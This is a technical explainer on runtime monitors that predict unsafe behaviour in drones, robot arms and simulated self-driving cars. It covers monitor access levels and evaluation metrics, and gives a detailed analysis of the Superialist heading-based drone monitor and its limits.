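# Black-box, gray-box and white-box prediction of unsafe behaviour in robots and drones

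## What black-box, gray-box and white-box monitors can see

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the controller of a robot or drone and raises an alarm when it predicts or detects unsafe or failing behaviour. The alarm gives the machine time to stop, replan or hand control to a human. Engineers classify monitors by how much access they have to the component they monitor. A black-box monitor reads only the component's inputs and outputs. A white-box monitor reads or depends on the component's internals, and a gray-box monitor has partial access to them. The terms come from software testing and security, where a tester may or may not have the source code.

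### Where each monitor reads

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, flies around obstacles. The autopilot first computes waypoints to its goal, each with three coordinates and a heading, without accounting for obstacles. A separate avoidance module compares those waypoints with data from cameras and distance sensors, and moves any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle. The autopilot then steers the drone along the corrected waypoints.

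The planner here is the avoidance module, which decides where the machine moves next. A black-box monitor reads the waypoints that enter and leave the module, and perhaps the machine's resulting position. A white-box monitor needs a probe inside the module to read, for example, the scores that a path search assigns to its candidates.

In many recent robot arms, a neural network replaces the planner. This network, called a policy, maps observations to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, uses notation that fits nearly any monitor. At time $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$, computes an internal vector $e_t$ (a hidden state), then outputs an action chunk $A_t = [a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}]$, the next $H$ actions. The robot executes some or all of these actions,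 and the policy plans again. Meanwhile, the monitor computes a failure score $s_t$ from the data it has received so far and raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$. A black-box monitor computes the score from $o$ and $A$ alone, while a white-box monitor can also use $e$.

### Access is a bundle of permissions

In practice, a monitor may be given one kind of access without the others, so black-box, gray-box and white-box are not points on a single scale.

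| What the monitor may use | Example on a robot arm | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, instruction, joint positions | Black-box |
| Outputs | Action chunks | Black-box |
| The right to query again | Drawing more action chunks for the same image | Gray-box, though usage varies |
| Training data | The demonstrations behind the policy | Data-box |
| Hidden states, weights, gradients | The vector before the last layer | White-box |
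| The right to modify or retrain | Training several copies of the policy | White-box, though usage varies |

Much of the confusion over these labels comes from whether a monitor may query the model again. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which defines the levels for AI auditors, counts designing inputs and querying the system as black-box access. An auditor has hours or days to do this, but a robot arm in mid-grasp has a fraction of a second, and every extra query takes computing time away from control. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared its monitor with three others that drew 32 samples at each decision, and had to run those three on recordings because none could keep up with the robot. "Gray-box" therefore suits a monitor that resamples, even if it never accesses the model's weights. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026)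 uses a different grouping, placing resampling methods with the detectors that rely on external features.

Sources also disagree about where access to training data belongs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in white-box access, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically leaves it out. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) classify methods that use training data as black-box because those methods take nothing from inside the model. The term data-box removes the ambiguity because it means access to the monitored component's training data but not to its internals. In practice, developers differ in what they can access. Sharifi and colleagues point out that a carmaker that buys a perception network from a supplier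 often has neither the data nor the weights. A laboratory that fine-tunes an open VLA on its own demonstrations has the weights and at least that part of the data.

Different fields label access to hidden states differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list hidden activations under gray-box access and reserve "white-box" for full access, including gradients and the right to fine-tune. Robotics papers tend to call any monitor that reads a hidden state white-box. The label can also depend on which outputs a method needs. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) distinguishes a classifier's raw scores, the probabilities computed from them and the final answer alone, and calls a method gray-box if it needs the raw scores. An ensemble of separately trained networks requires retraining but need not read any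 hidden state, yet Sharifi and colleagues list ensembles among white-box methods.

The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* is gray-box, but its two halves need different kinds of access. The first half compares the features before the policy's last layer with their mean and covariance over the fine-tuning data, so it needs both hidden states and that data. It usually also needs an extra query, because it gets clean features by running the network again from a fixed noise sample, unless the policy itself can start from that sample. The second half needs only the policy's outputs, since it compares successive action chunks where they overlap. "Gray-box" is a fair summary of the whole monitor, but a user without the fine-tuning data can run only the second half.

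### Four different targets

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup of water on a shelf. If the lighting differs from anything in its training data, the arm is in an unusual situation. If it starts left, stops, and then starts right, it has made an uncertain decision, meaning that its control is inconsistent or erratic within a short time. If it runs out of time with the cup still in its gripper, it has failed the task. If it places the cup but spills half the water and knocks a glass off the shelf, it has completed the task but entered an unsafe state along the way.

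Studies often predict one of these and report it as another. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019), for example, used how unusual a car's camera images were to predict crashes and departures from the road. This can work, but unusual inputs don't always lead to failure. A policy that generalises can succeed in an unfamiliar kitchen, and *SAFE* rejects the assumption that unfamiliarity means failure. Seligmann and colleagues also note that some failures come from inconsistent actions with no visible anomaly. A wrong internal judgement may also be harmless. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, a self-driving car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Uncertainty doesn't always lead to unsafe behaviour either. In one set of drone flights that Khatiri and colleagues labelled by hand, 16 of the 32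 uncertain flights stayed safe.

Whether a robot fails its task is a poor guide to whether it enters an unsafe state, and this matters most for robot arms. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) added safety limits to simulated tasks that researchers already use to rank VLAs. The limits include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of displacement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object in transport. They applied each limit only where the task does not require breaking it. All fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% still broke a limit in 18–28% of their rollouts (recorded attempts at a task). In a kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of the successful rollouts were unsafe. These shares depend on the limits chosen, and 5 millimetres is strict. But *SafeStage* (2026), which assigns safety requirements to its tasks, found that 70.84%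 of successful rollouts violated them.

*SAFE* labels a rollout 1 if the robot fails the task and 0 if it succeeds. If the arm slams a bottle into the shelf but leaves it standing, the rollout gets a 0, so the monitor learns to treat the slam as normal. A monitor that detects failed tasks very accurately may therefore still miss much of what a safety engineer would call dangerous.

Engineers can often define an unsafe state as a number, which is an advantage when predicting it. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, Sharifi and colleagues use the distance from the centreline minus five metres. A value of zero or more is a violation, and a monitor can forecast the value itself.

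### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A monitor can detect a failure already under way or predict one that has yet to happen, and *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its detector scores the current camera image. Its predictor takes the same image and the action chunk that the policy has just proposed, estimates how the scene will look to the detector after the robot carries out those actions, and scores that estimate. Either score can trigger the alarm. On ten long tabletop tasks with the VLA OpenVLA, the detector alone raised its first alarm 45% of the way through a failed rollout on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. Adding the predictor reduced this to 33%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, also rose slightly, from 74.4% to 77.0%.

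Many VLA studies cannot clearly separate alarms raised before a failure from those raised after it, because nobody has marked when each failure began. *SAFE* gives each rollout a single label. Liu and colleagues train on a risk target that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at its end, whatever happened in between. An "early" alarm in such a study is early relative to the end of the recording, and may come before or after, for example, the arm drops a pot. The drone work is stricter, since Khatiri and colleagues measure the time until the drone comes within one metre of an obstacle.

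### Measuring a monitor

Take 100 invented flights, of which 20 became unsafe, and a monitor that raised 25 alarms.

| | Became unsafe | Stayed safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| No alarm | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall, the share of unsafe flights that drew an alarm, is 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 15 of 25, or 60%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 67%. The false-alarm rate is 10 of 80 safe flights, or 12.5%. Accuracy is 85%, only 5 points above the 80% that a monitor would score if it never raised an alarm.

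Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe flights are. If only 20 flights in 1,000 were unsafe, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate would raise 15 correct alarms and about 120 false ones, and its precision would fall to 11%. Test sets in this field often contain many failures by design, so readers can infer little about routine operation from their precision figures.

ROC-AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold or the mix of safe and unsafe flights. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The table holds 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, so if the unsafe flight has the higher score in 1,280 of them, ROC-AUC is 80%. Random scoring would give 50% on average. ROC-AUC measures how well a score separates good rollouts from bad, but not when an alarm would sound. Huang and colleagues partly address this limitation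 by computing ROC-AUC from only the first quarter of each rollout.

Lead time is the time between the first alarm and the unsafe state or failure. Studies with no marked moment of failure, such as that of Liu and colleagues, usually report the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout instead. Lead time is useful only if it exceeds the time that the robot or its operator needs to react. A monitor's inputs also limit how early it can raise an alarm. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compared several signals step by step on one VLA. Disagreement between consecutive action chunks cannot be computed at the first step, because there is no earlier chunk, but by about the twelfth step it was among the signals that reached a ROC-AUC of 70–79%. Disagreement between the policy's actions under reworded instructions was available from the first step but was weak, with a ROC-AUC of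 around 60%.

Engineers still have to choose the score at which a monitor raises an alarm, and many of these studies use a conformal threshold, which is set from held-out successful rollouts. Suppose an engineer holds out 99 successes and accepts a false-alarm rate of 15%, the default in *ActProbe*. The engineer sorts the highest scores from each rollout and sets the threshold at the 85th from the bottom. If a new successful rollout resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Fifteen of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%. *SAFE* uses a conformal threshold that changes during the rollout.

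The guarantee limits only the false-alarm rate, and only on tasks like those in the held-out set. It does not cover recall. A 15% limit also does not mean that an alarm is 85% likely to be right. In the table above, the false-alarm rate is 12.5%, but 40% of the alarms are false.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and generalisability

Effectiveness is how accurately and how early a monitor predicts unsafe behaviour or failure. The measures above all belong to it.

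Efficiency is how little computation, memory, data and engineering a monitor needs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) divides the computing requirements into the time to fit the monitor, the amount it must store, and the time to score a new policy step. The score must be ready before the next chunk of actions, which leaves 120 milliseconds if the robot executes six actions at 50 per second, or 400 milliseconds if it executes eight at 20 per second. *ActProbe* takes about 3 milliseconds. Data can be harder to provide than computing, because somebody must let the robot fail to train a monitor that learns from failures. Seligmann and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need failure data.

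Generalisability is how well a monitor works, without refitting, on other tasks, planners, policies or robots. Each kind of transfer needs a separate test. *SAFE* holds back three of ten tasks and tests its detector on them, which shows transfer between tasks under one policy. Moving a detector like this to another policy is harder, because monitors built on a policy's own features need refitting for each policy (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*).

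Khatiri and colleagues claim that effectiveness, efficiency and generalisability conflict, and that a black-box monitor of uncertainty can get better at predicting unsafe flight only by becoming less efficient and less generalisable. They argue that their own lightweight monitor carries over easily to other planners and robots, whereas "any white-box alternative will be inherently bound to a specific use case".

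## A drone monitored through its waypoints alone

Khatiri and colleagues base this claim on Superialist, a black-box monitor they built for drones running PX4. Superialist reads only the heading that the planner commands, and raises an alarm when the heading swings in a way it doesn't in ordinary flight. It detects hesitation very well but predicts unsafe flight much less well, for a reason that bears directly on whether a monitor needs access to the planner's internals.

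### What goes into the planner and what comes out

The avoidance module, PX4-Avoidance, runs on a separate computer aboard the drone and exchanges messages with the autopilot. PX4's *Path Planning Interface* describes the exchange. Five times a second, the autopilot sends the waypoint the drone is flying towards and the one after it. The module replies with a stream of setpoints, each with a position, a velocity, a heading and a turning speed. If no reply arrives for half a second, the drone stops its mission and holds its position.

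When a box blocks the straight line to the next waypoint, the module returns a point off to one side. As the drone moves and turns, its camera picks up more of the scene and the module returns a new point, so the path around the box is the result of many small decisions. According to PX4, the module's most developed planner does not store the surroundings it has already explored, so it does not compute optimal paths. A drone with such a planner can easily turn left, lose sight of a gap on the right, and turn back.

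Khatiri and colleagues monitored the corrected waypoints rather than the drone's measured position because hesitation shows most clearly in the waypoints. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, attributes this to the drone's inertia, which stops it from following every change when the commands flip back and forth and makes its actual path much smoother.

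### Why the monitor keeps only the heading

Khatiri and colleagues compared the coordinates and heading of each corrected waypoint, separately and together, and found that heading alone was the most reliable sign of hesitation. The drone's only stereo camera faces forward, so the drone has to turn to look around. PX4's *Obstacle Avoidance* says that the avoidance module has full control of the heading and that the drone always moves within its current field of view. When the planner keeps switching between routes past an obstacle, the commanded heading swings from side to side.

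Adding the coordinates made the model overfit, meaning it fitted its training flights too closely to be useful on others. A likely reason is that all the flights followed one mission with three waypoints. A network given coordinates can learn that route instead of what steady flight looks like.

### From headings to an alarm

Superialist first corrects the headings, which PX4 records between −180° and 180°. When a drone facing 175° turns another 10°, its recorded heading jumps to −175°, as if it had spun through 350°. Superialist adds or subtracts 360° wherever two neighbouring values differ by more than 180°, so the −175° becomes 185°.

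It then cuts the series into overlapping 5-second windows of 25 headings each, with a new window starting every 2.5 seconds. The monitor subtracts each window's average from the headings in it, so that the window shows how the drone is turning regardless of which way it faces. For example, headings of 88°, 90° and 92° become −2°, 0° and 2°, and so do headings of 8°, 10° and 12°.

The centred headings $\hat r_1, \ldots, \hat r_{25}$ go into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the series, do the compressing, and two more layers rebuild the series as $\tilde r_1, \ldots, \tilde r_{25}$. The reconstruction loss of window $k$ is the mean squared difference between the two:

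$$L_k = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}(\hat r_i - \tilde r_i)^2$$

An autoencoder that has seen only calm flight rebuilds calm flight accurately. Erratic turning is unfamiliar to it, so the loss goes up.

To find calm flight, Khatiri and colleagues kept only those training windows after which the drone stayed more than 3 metres from every obstacle for 50 seconds. This left 17,191 of 37,810 windows. The filtering required no human labelling, but it did require the obstacles' positions. A simulator provides these automatically. On a real drone, getting them would take a survey of the site or a good distance sensor, although only for training, since the finished monitor uses nothing except the headings.

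A single window makes a poor alarm, because the loss also jumps when the drone makes an intended turn at a waypoint or changes flight mode. Superialist therefore averages the last four windows and raises an alarm when

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(L_k + L_{k-1} + L_{k-2} + L_{k-3}\right) > 0.3$$

If one window has a loss of 0.8 and the other three have 0.05, the average is about 0.24 and the monitor raises no alarm. With two windows at 0.8, the average rises to 0.43 and the alarm sounds. Averaging adds some delay because four half-overlapping windows span 12.5 seconds of flight.

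Khatiri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 from the training data, where most calm windows had a loss below 0.05, few had more than 0.2, and the highest reached 0.4. They picked a value near the top of that range, accepting some false alarms in return for early detection. Only 39 training windows, from four flights, exceeded it, and inspection showed that all 39 were real hesitation that the distance filter had failed to remove. Unlike a conformal threshold, 0.3 comes with no guarantee about the false-alarm rate on new flights.

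### Making and labelling the flights

Drones left to themselves in a simulator seldom get into trouble, so Khatiri and colleagues searched for trouble. Their tool Surrealist places two boxes in the drone's way, flies the mission, then moves, rotates or resizes one box and flies again. It keeps changes that lower a score:

$$\text{score} = \min_{p}\sum_{o} d(p,o) \; - \; \overline{\text{DTW}}$$

The first term is the smallest sum of distances from any point $p$ on the flight path to all the obstacles $o$. It is low when the drone squeezes between the boxes. The second term measures how far repeated flights through the same layout stray from their average path. (DTW, or dynamic time warping, compares the shapes of two paths even when one drone flew faster than the other.) The search counts this term only above a fixed cut-off, because no two flights are identical.

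The search began from six layouts and produced about 5,000 flights, nine for each new layout. Khatiri and colleagues took the most varied of the six resulting datasets, which had 107 layouts, and used 86 of them for training. The other 21 layouts gave a test set of 189 flights. A second test set of 542 flights came from an older version of Surrealist, which scored layouts only by how close the drone came to the obstacles.

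Three authors then looked at a plot of each test flight and labelled it safe or unsafe, and certain or uncertain, settling disagreements by majority vote. A flight was unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or passed between 1 and 3 metres away on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. It was uncertain if part of its path looked erratic or indecisive. One early change of direction did not count, because a drone may need to turn when it first detects an obstacle. The three disagreed on 10.5% of flights in the newer test set and 6.5% in the older one, mostly borderline cases.

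| Labels given by people | Newer test set | Older test set |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and unsafe | 16 | 123 |
| Uncertain but safe | 16 | 43 |
| Certain but unsafe | 9 | 15 |
| Certain and safe | 148 | 361 |
| Total | 189 | 542 |

The two labels agree on 87% and 89% of flights. Some of that agreement may be an artefact, because the labellers judged hesitation and safety from the same plot, which highlighted how close the drone had come to an obstacle. A labeller who saw a near miss may have been quicker to call the path indecisive. The study's definition of decision uncertainty also lists "even crashing into nearby obstacles" as a possible symptom.

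### Good at hesitation, worse at danger

Superialist was very good at detecting flights labelled uncertain. On the newer test set, it raised an alarm in 30 flights, 27 of which were uncertain, and missed 5 uncertain flights, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 84.4%. On the older set, 155 of its 162 alarms were correct and it missed 11 uncertain flights, for a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 93.4%.

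Superialist's network was trained only on flight far from obstacles, but it does not flag every flight near them. In the older test set, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 199 flights. Only 166 flights were uncertain, so at least 33 of the close flights were certain, meaning that the drone did not hesitate. Superialist raised an alarm in only 7 certain flights across the whole set, so it raised none in at least 26 of the close, certain flights.

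Khatiri and colleagues then compared the same alarms with the safety labels.

| Alarms against safety labels | Newer test set | Older test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, alarm | 13 | 120 |
| Unsafe, no alarm | 12 | 18 |
| Safe, alarm | 17 | 42 |
| Safe, no alarm | 147 | 362 |
| Precision | 13/30 = 43.3% | 120/162 = 74.1% |
| Recall | 13/25 = 52.0% | 120/138 = 87.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 17/164 = 10.4% | 42/404 = 10.4% |
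| Accuracy | 160/189 = 84.7% | 482/542 = 88.9% |

The precision and recall match the published figures. The false-alarm rate, which the study does not list among its measures, is the same in both sets, so the older set's much higher precision comes from its unsafe flights. They are about twice as common there (25.5% against 13.2%), and Superialist catches a larger share of them.

A monitor that never raised an alarm would be 86.8% accurate on the newer test set, two percentage points more than Superialist. On the older set it would be 74.5% accurate, well below Superialist's 88.9%.

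The newer figures also rest on only 25 unsafe flights, so a 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 34% to 70%. That calculation treats the flights as independent, which they are not, because the 189 flights share 21 layouts. The older set has 138 unsafe flights over 53 layouts, so it is the better guide to how Superialist performs on flights like those in that set.

Khatiri and colleagues note that one remote pilot may watch up to 20 drones at a time. With a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, about two of them would set off an alarm if all 20 were flying safely through courses as awkward as these. Ordinary delivery flights should be calmer, so false alarms and unsafe flights would probably both be rarer.

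### Fifty seconds of warning

On average, the first alarm came 50.2 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle in the newer test set, and 42.4 seconds before in the older one. When the alarm came, the drone was on average 3.45 metres from the nearest obstacle in the newer set and 3.72 metres in the older one. These averages cover only the unsafe flights that Superialist caught, since it gave no warning on the ones it missed.

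The drones took fifty seconds to cover two and a half metres, closing in at about 5 centimetres per second on average, because they were hovering near the boxes and turning this way and that. At the planner's speed, which PX4 gives as about 3 metres per second, a drone would be inside the 1-metre zone in under a second. In one flight that Khatiri and colleagues plot, the first alarm comes about 90 seconds after take-off and the drone enters the unsafe area at around 300 seconds. In another, the alarm comes at about 50 seconds and the crash at about 90.

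The warning is long partly because of the hesitation that triggers it. A pilot who sees a drone hesitate for 40 seconds has ample time to take over, so the monitor is useful for flights like these. But the figure is a poor guide to how much warning a pilot would get from a drone that approaches at full speed and swerves late. Such a drone would cover about 37 metres during the 12.5 seconds of data that Superialist averages. A few very long hovers could also raise the average, and a median or shortest lead time would be more informative for anyone designing the response to an alarm.

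### Where the ceiling comes from

Half of the uncertain flights in the newer test set ended safely, as did 26% of those in the older one. An imaginary detector that found every uncertain flight and no others would thus have a precision of exactly $p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{uncertain})$:

$$\frac{16}{32} = 50\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{123}{166} = 74.1\%$$

Its recall would be $p(\text{uncertain} \mid \text{unsafe})$, which is 16 of 25, or 64%, in the newer set and 123 of 138, or 89.1%, in the older. Khatiri and colleagues call these upper bounds. Superialist nearly reaches them on the older set, with 74.1% precision and 87.0% recall, so a better autoencoder would improve the results there by almost nothing.

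Most of the errors come from using hesitation as a proxy for unsafe behaviour. Of the 17 false alarms in the newer set, at most 3 can have come from flights without hesitation, because Superialist raised an alarm in only 3 such flights. At least 14 therefore came from flights in which the drone did hesitate but then found a safe way through. By the same reasoning, at least 35 of the 42 false alarms in the older set were correct detections of a harmless hesitation.

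Khatiri and colleagues show two flights that were unsafe yet certain. The drone adjusts its direction several times to improve its path, then commits without hesitating to a final route that takes it too close to a box. MazraehKhatiri describes such a path as confident but incorrect. A monitor that looks for hesitation cannot detect flights like these, which made up at least 7 of the 12 misses in the newer set and 8 of the 18 in the older set.

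Neither ratio mentions access. Both compare two labels that people gave after the flight, and they would stay the same if the detector of hesitation sat inside the planner. A white-box monitor that read the scores of the path search and flagged exactly the same uncertain flights would have a precision of 50% and 74% too. (It might of course measure some other kind of uncertainty, one that only the scores reveal. That would be a different proxy with a ceiling of its own, and nobody knows whether it would be higher.)

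A black-box monitor, for its part, does not have to use hesitation as its target. Write $W$ for all the waypoints up to the present. Superialist's alarm is one function of $W$ among many. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the monitor with the highest recall for a given false-alarm rate is the one that raises an alarm when

$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid W)$$

exceeds some level. A detector trained directly on unsafe flights tries to estimate this probability. It reads the same waypoints as Superialist, so it is just as much a black-box monitor, and with enough data it can do no worse. If harmless and dangerous hesitation differ at all in the waypoints, say in how long the swinging lasts or in where the drone moves meanwhile, the detector could learn the difference and beat 50%.

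Even Superialist could in principle exceed the supposed upper bound, because its loss is a continuous score while the label is binary. If the most violent swings lead to unsafe behaviour more often than the mild ones, a threshold above 0.3 would exclude many harmless cases and raise precision, but it would also lower recall somewhat. Khatiri and colleagues report results only for 0.3, so precision and recall at other thresholds are unknown.

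The existing data could be used to train a direct detector. In 325 of the 767 training flights the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and the dataset records the smallest distance in every window. Labels from a 1.5-metre rule differ from the human safety labels in 9% and 12% of test flights, which is tolerable for training. Nobody in the study trained such a detector, and there are two reasons to expect it to fall short of what is mathematically possible. First, the coordinates already caused overfitting, and a supervised network could also memorise where the two boxes tend to stand. Second, the same layout can give a safe flight on one run and an unsafe one on the next, and 50 seconds before the event the outcome may still depend on the planner's next few choices. In that case no monitor could be sure so early, however deep its access, and higher precision would require a later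 alarm.

The unsafe yet certain flights are the best argument for reading more than the waypoints, since a smooth path looks the same whether or not there is a box beside it. A monitor can use obstacle distances to supply the missing information, the box's position, and still be black-box. PX4 lists these distances among the messages that the local planner sends to the autopilot, so they pass through the interface that Superialist monitors. If the drone grazes a box outside its forward camera's view, however, the distances will be wrong, and probing the planner would not help either, because everything it computes from the same camera will also be wrong.

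This limit comes from using uncertainty as a proxy for danger, and it also depends on the test. The older version of Surrealist kept narrowing a gap between two boxes, so the drone became uncertain in the same place it was in danger, and 74% of uncertain flights were unsafe. The newer version also rewarded varied behaviour, and the share fell to 50%. In open country, a drone's uncertainty may be harmless nearly every time.

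### A trade-off argued but not measured

Khatiri and colleagues argue instead that better prediction of unsafe flight means "sacrificing 'efficiency' and 'generalizability' in favor of 'effectiveness'", because it requires information from inside the planner. They recommend adding white-box signals to the black-box ones. However, one of the extra features they want to try next is the drone's speed, which can be observed from outside.

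The study tests only a black-box monitor. Its results show that this monitor is imperfect, but they do not show whether a white-box monitor would predict better, how much slower it would be, or how much harder to move to another planner. Measuring the trade-off would require putting a white-box probe into PX4-Avoidance, running both monitors on the same 731 test flights, and comparing their computing time and their recall at equal false-alarm rates. It would also require moving both monitors to a second planner and recording how much work each one took.

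There is also little evidence that Superialist itself generalises. Its training flights came from the newer search, yet it did at least as well on the older test set as on the newer one, so it works with a different way of placing boxes. But all the flights used one planner, one drone and one simulator. Every planner outputs some kind of movement command, which is the argument for easy transfer, but a new robot would still need its own calm flights, a retrained autoencoder and a new threshold.

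The heading may also not be a useful signal for every drone. PX4 offers a simulated version of the drone with three depth sensors, facing left, right and forward. That drone can sense obstacles to its sides without turning, so its hesitation may hardly show in the heading. An engineer would have to search again for a useful signal, as Khatiri and colleagues did when they compared coordinates and headings.

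Even a black-box monitor depends on the interface it reads. PX4's current *Path Planning Interface* page marks the waypoint exchange as removed in version 1.15 and warns against using it in any version, on the grounds that the code had become hard to maintain. MAVLink's *Path Planning Protocol (Trajectory Interface)*, which specifies the messages, states that no current flight software uses them. In *How to implement onboard workflow with PX4 version 1.16.0?*, a developer named Sayan reported that the message definitions were gone from version 1.16 and asked what had replaced them. To run Superialist on an up-to-date PX4 drone, an engineer would have to connect it to another source of heading commands. That would take much less work than rebuilding a probe for a planner that is no longer maintained, so black-box monitoring still has an advantage, though a smaller one than "easily deployed"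 suggests.

PX4-Avoidance is now used mainly as a test subject. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) tests it, following a drone-testing competition that ran each year from 2024 to 2026.

The experiments had no wind, and nothing moved except the drone because PX4-Avoidance is not designed to handle moving obstacles. Gusts could push a real drone off course and make the planner correct its heading repeatedly, which Superialist might wrongly flag as hesitation. They could also push a drone into a box after a steady approach. Noise in a real depth camera might have similar effects. MazraehKhatiri surveyed eight engineers at ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged inspection robots. They considered simulation good enough for finding flaws in navigation algorithms but worried about missing sensor noise and oversimplified obstacles.

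### What the group has done since

Khatiri and colleagues presented the study at ICSE, a large software engineering conference, in April 2026, with the same headline figures. The thesis, accepted that January, repeats the experiments and adds no second monitor. It also reports that ANYbotics adopted the group's testing tools for ANYmal, its four-legged robot, after its engineers used them to find faults in the company's navigation software. This shows that the tools for generating difficult layouts can be transferred from a drone to a walking robot, though Superialist was not transferred.

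The monitor may well work on ANYmal too. MazraehKhatiri saw ANYmal hesitate and move erratically in front of narrow gaps, much as the drone does, and its navigation software also sends high-level commands to a lower-level controller. The thesis proposes training a new autoencoder on ANYmal's normal commands. It also proposes a gray-box version of the monitor that would combine the commands with either the planner's costmap (a grid that marks how risky each spot is) or changes in the planner's internal state, to try to distinguish harmless hesitation from dangerous hesitation. Both were still plans in January 2026.

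The University of Bern's *Safe-2-Fly* project, which runs from 2025 to 2026 under the same grant acknowledged in the Superialist study, extracts formal rules of behaviour from recordings of simulated drone flights. If these rules describe how a safe flight looks from outside, a monitor could check for unsafe behaviour directly instead of using hesitation as a proxy.

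## A simulated self-driving car monitored from outside and from inside

Khatiri and colleagues left open the comparison with a white-box monitor, but researchers working on self-driving cars had already run a similar one. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested four kinds of monitor on the same recorded drives. SelfOracle uses only the camera images, while ThirdEye, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles use the driving network or retrained versions of it. The network is very simple by 2026 standards, but the experiment separates failures caused by bad weather from those caused by faults in the network, and the ranking of the monitors changes with the cause.

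### The car, its failures and the score

The driving network is DAVE-2, which the chipmaker NVIDIA published in 2016. It takes one image from a front camera and outputs a steering angle between −25° and 25°. It learned from images of human driving in sunshine, and it drives around a closed track at 30 miles per hour in a simulator from Udacity, an online school. It fails when the car leaves the track.

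Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) assembled the drives for *ThirdEye*. In 21 laps, both the weather and the light were extreme, such as snow at night. Another 30 laps had milder rain, fog or snow in normal light. The last 20 had sunny weather but a faulty network. A tool called DeepCrime had introduced the faults by imitating developers' mistakes, such as mislabelled training images or a badly chosen learning rate. Grewal and colleagues counted 265 failures and checked whether each monitor raised an alarm in windows reaching from one to three seconds before the car left the track. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres in three seconds.

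They scored the monitors by $F_3$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives recall nine times the weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

A monitor that catches every failure but is wrong in half its alarms scores 91%, while one that raises no false alarms but misses half the failures scores 53%. The measure suits a setting where a missed crash is far worse than a needless warning, but it penalises false alarms only lightly. If one window in ten preceded a failure, a monitor that sounded its alarm constantly would also score 53%.

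The false alarms come from separate sunny laps, one for each set of failures, with a sound network at the wheel. A monitor therefore pays no penalty for raising the alarm in rain that the car handles well. (Grewal and colleagues also describe precision as measured in anomalous conditions, which is hard to square with that procedure.)

### How each monitor scores an image

SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana built in 2019, uses an autoencoder trained on images of sunny driving and scores each image by its reconstruction loss, as the drone's monitor does with headings. To set the alarm level, they fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the losses from ordinary driving. In their worked example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average loss is 15/392, or about 0.038. An engineer who accepts false alarms 1% of the time sets the level at about 0.065, where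 only 1% of the curve lies above it. For 5%, the level is about 0.056. The threshold's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits the losses, and this one fitted well. When set for 5%, the best version of SelfOracle raised false alarms in 4.6% of ordinary windows.

That version caught 77% of the failures in Stocco and Calzana's own test, which used three driving networks. Its recall varied little between them, at 76%, 76% and 81%, which makes sense because the monitor does not examine the network. On laps with unusual weather, however, it raised false alarms in 12% of the windows that led to no failure, and only 28% of its alarms were correct. In *DeepGuard*, Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) used the same sort of score to trigger actions such as slowing down, emergency braking and leaving autonomous mode. They reported that these actions prevented 89% of the failures their monitor predicted.

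ThirdEye looks at what the network attends to. For each pixel of the image $x$, it computes how much the steering angle $f(x)$ would change if that pixel changed slightly:

$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

These gradients are noisy, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages the 20 results into an attention map. In ordinary driving, the map highlights the edges of the lane. Before a failure, much of the attention shifts to the background. ThirdEye reduces each map to a single number and compares it with a Gamma threshold.

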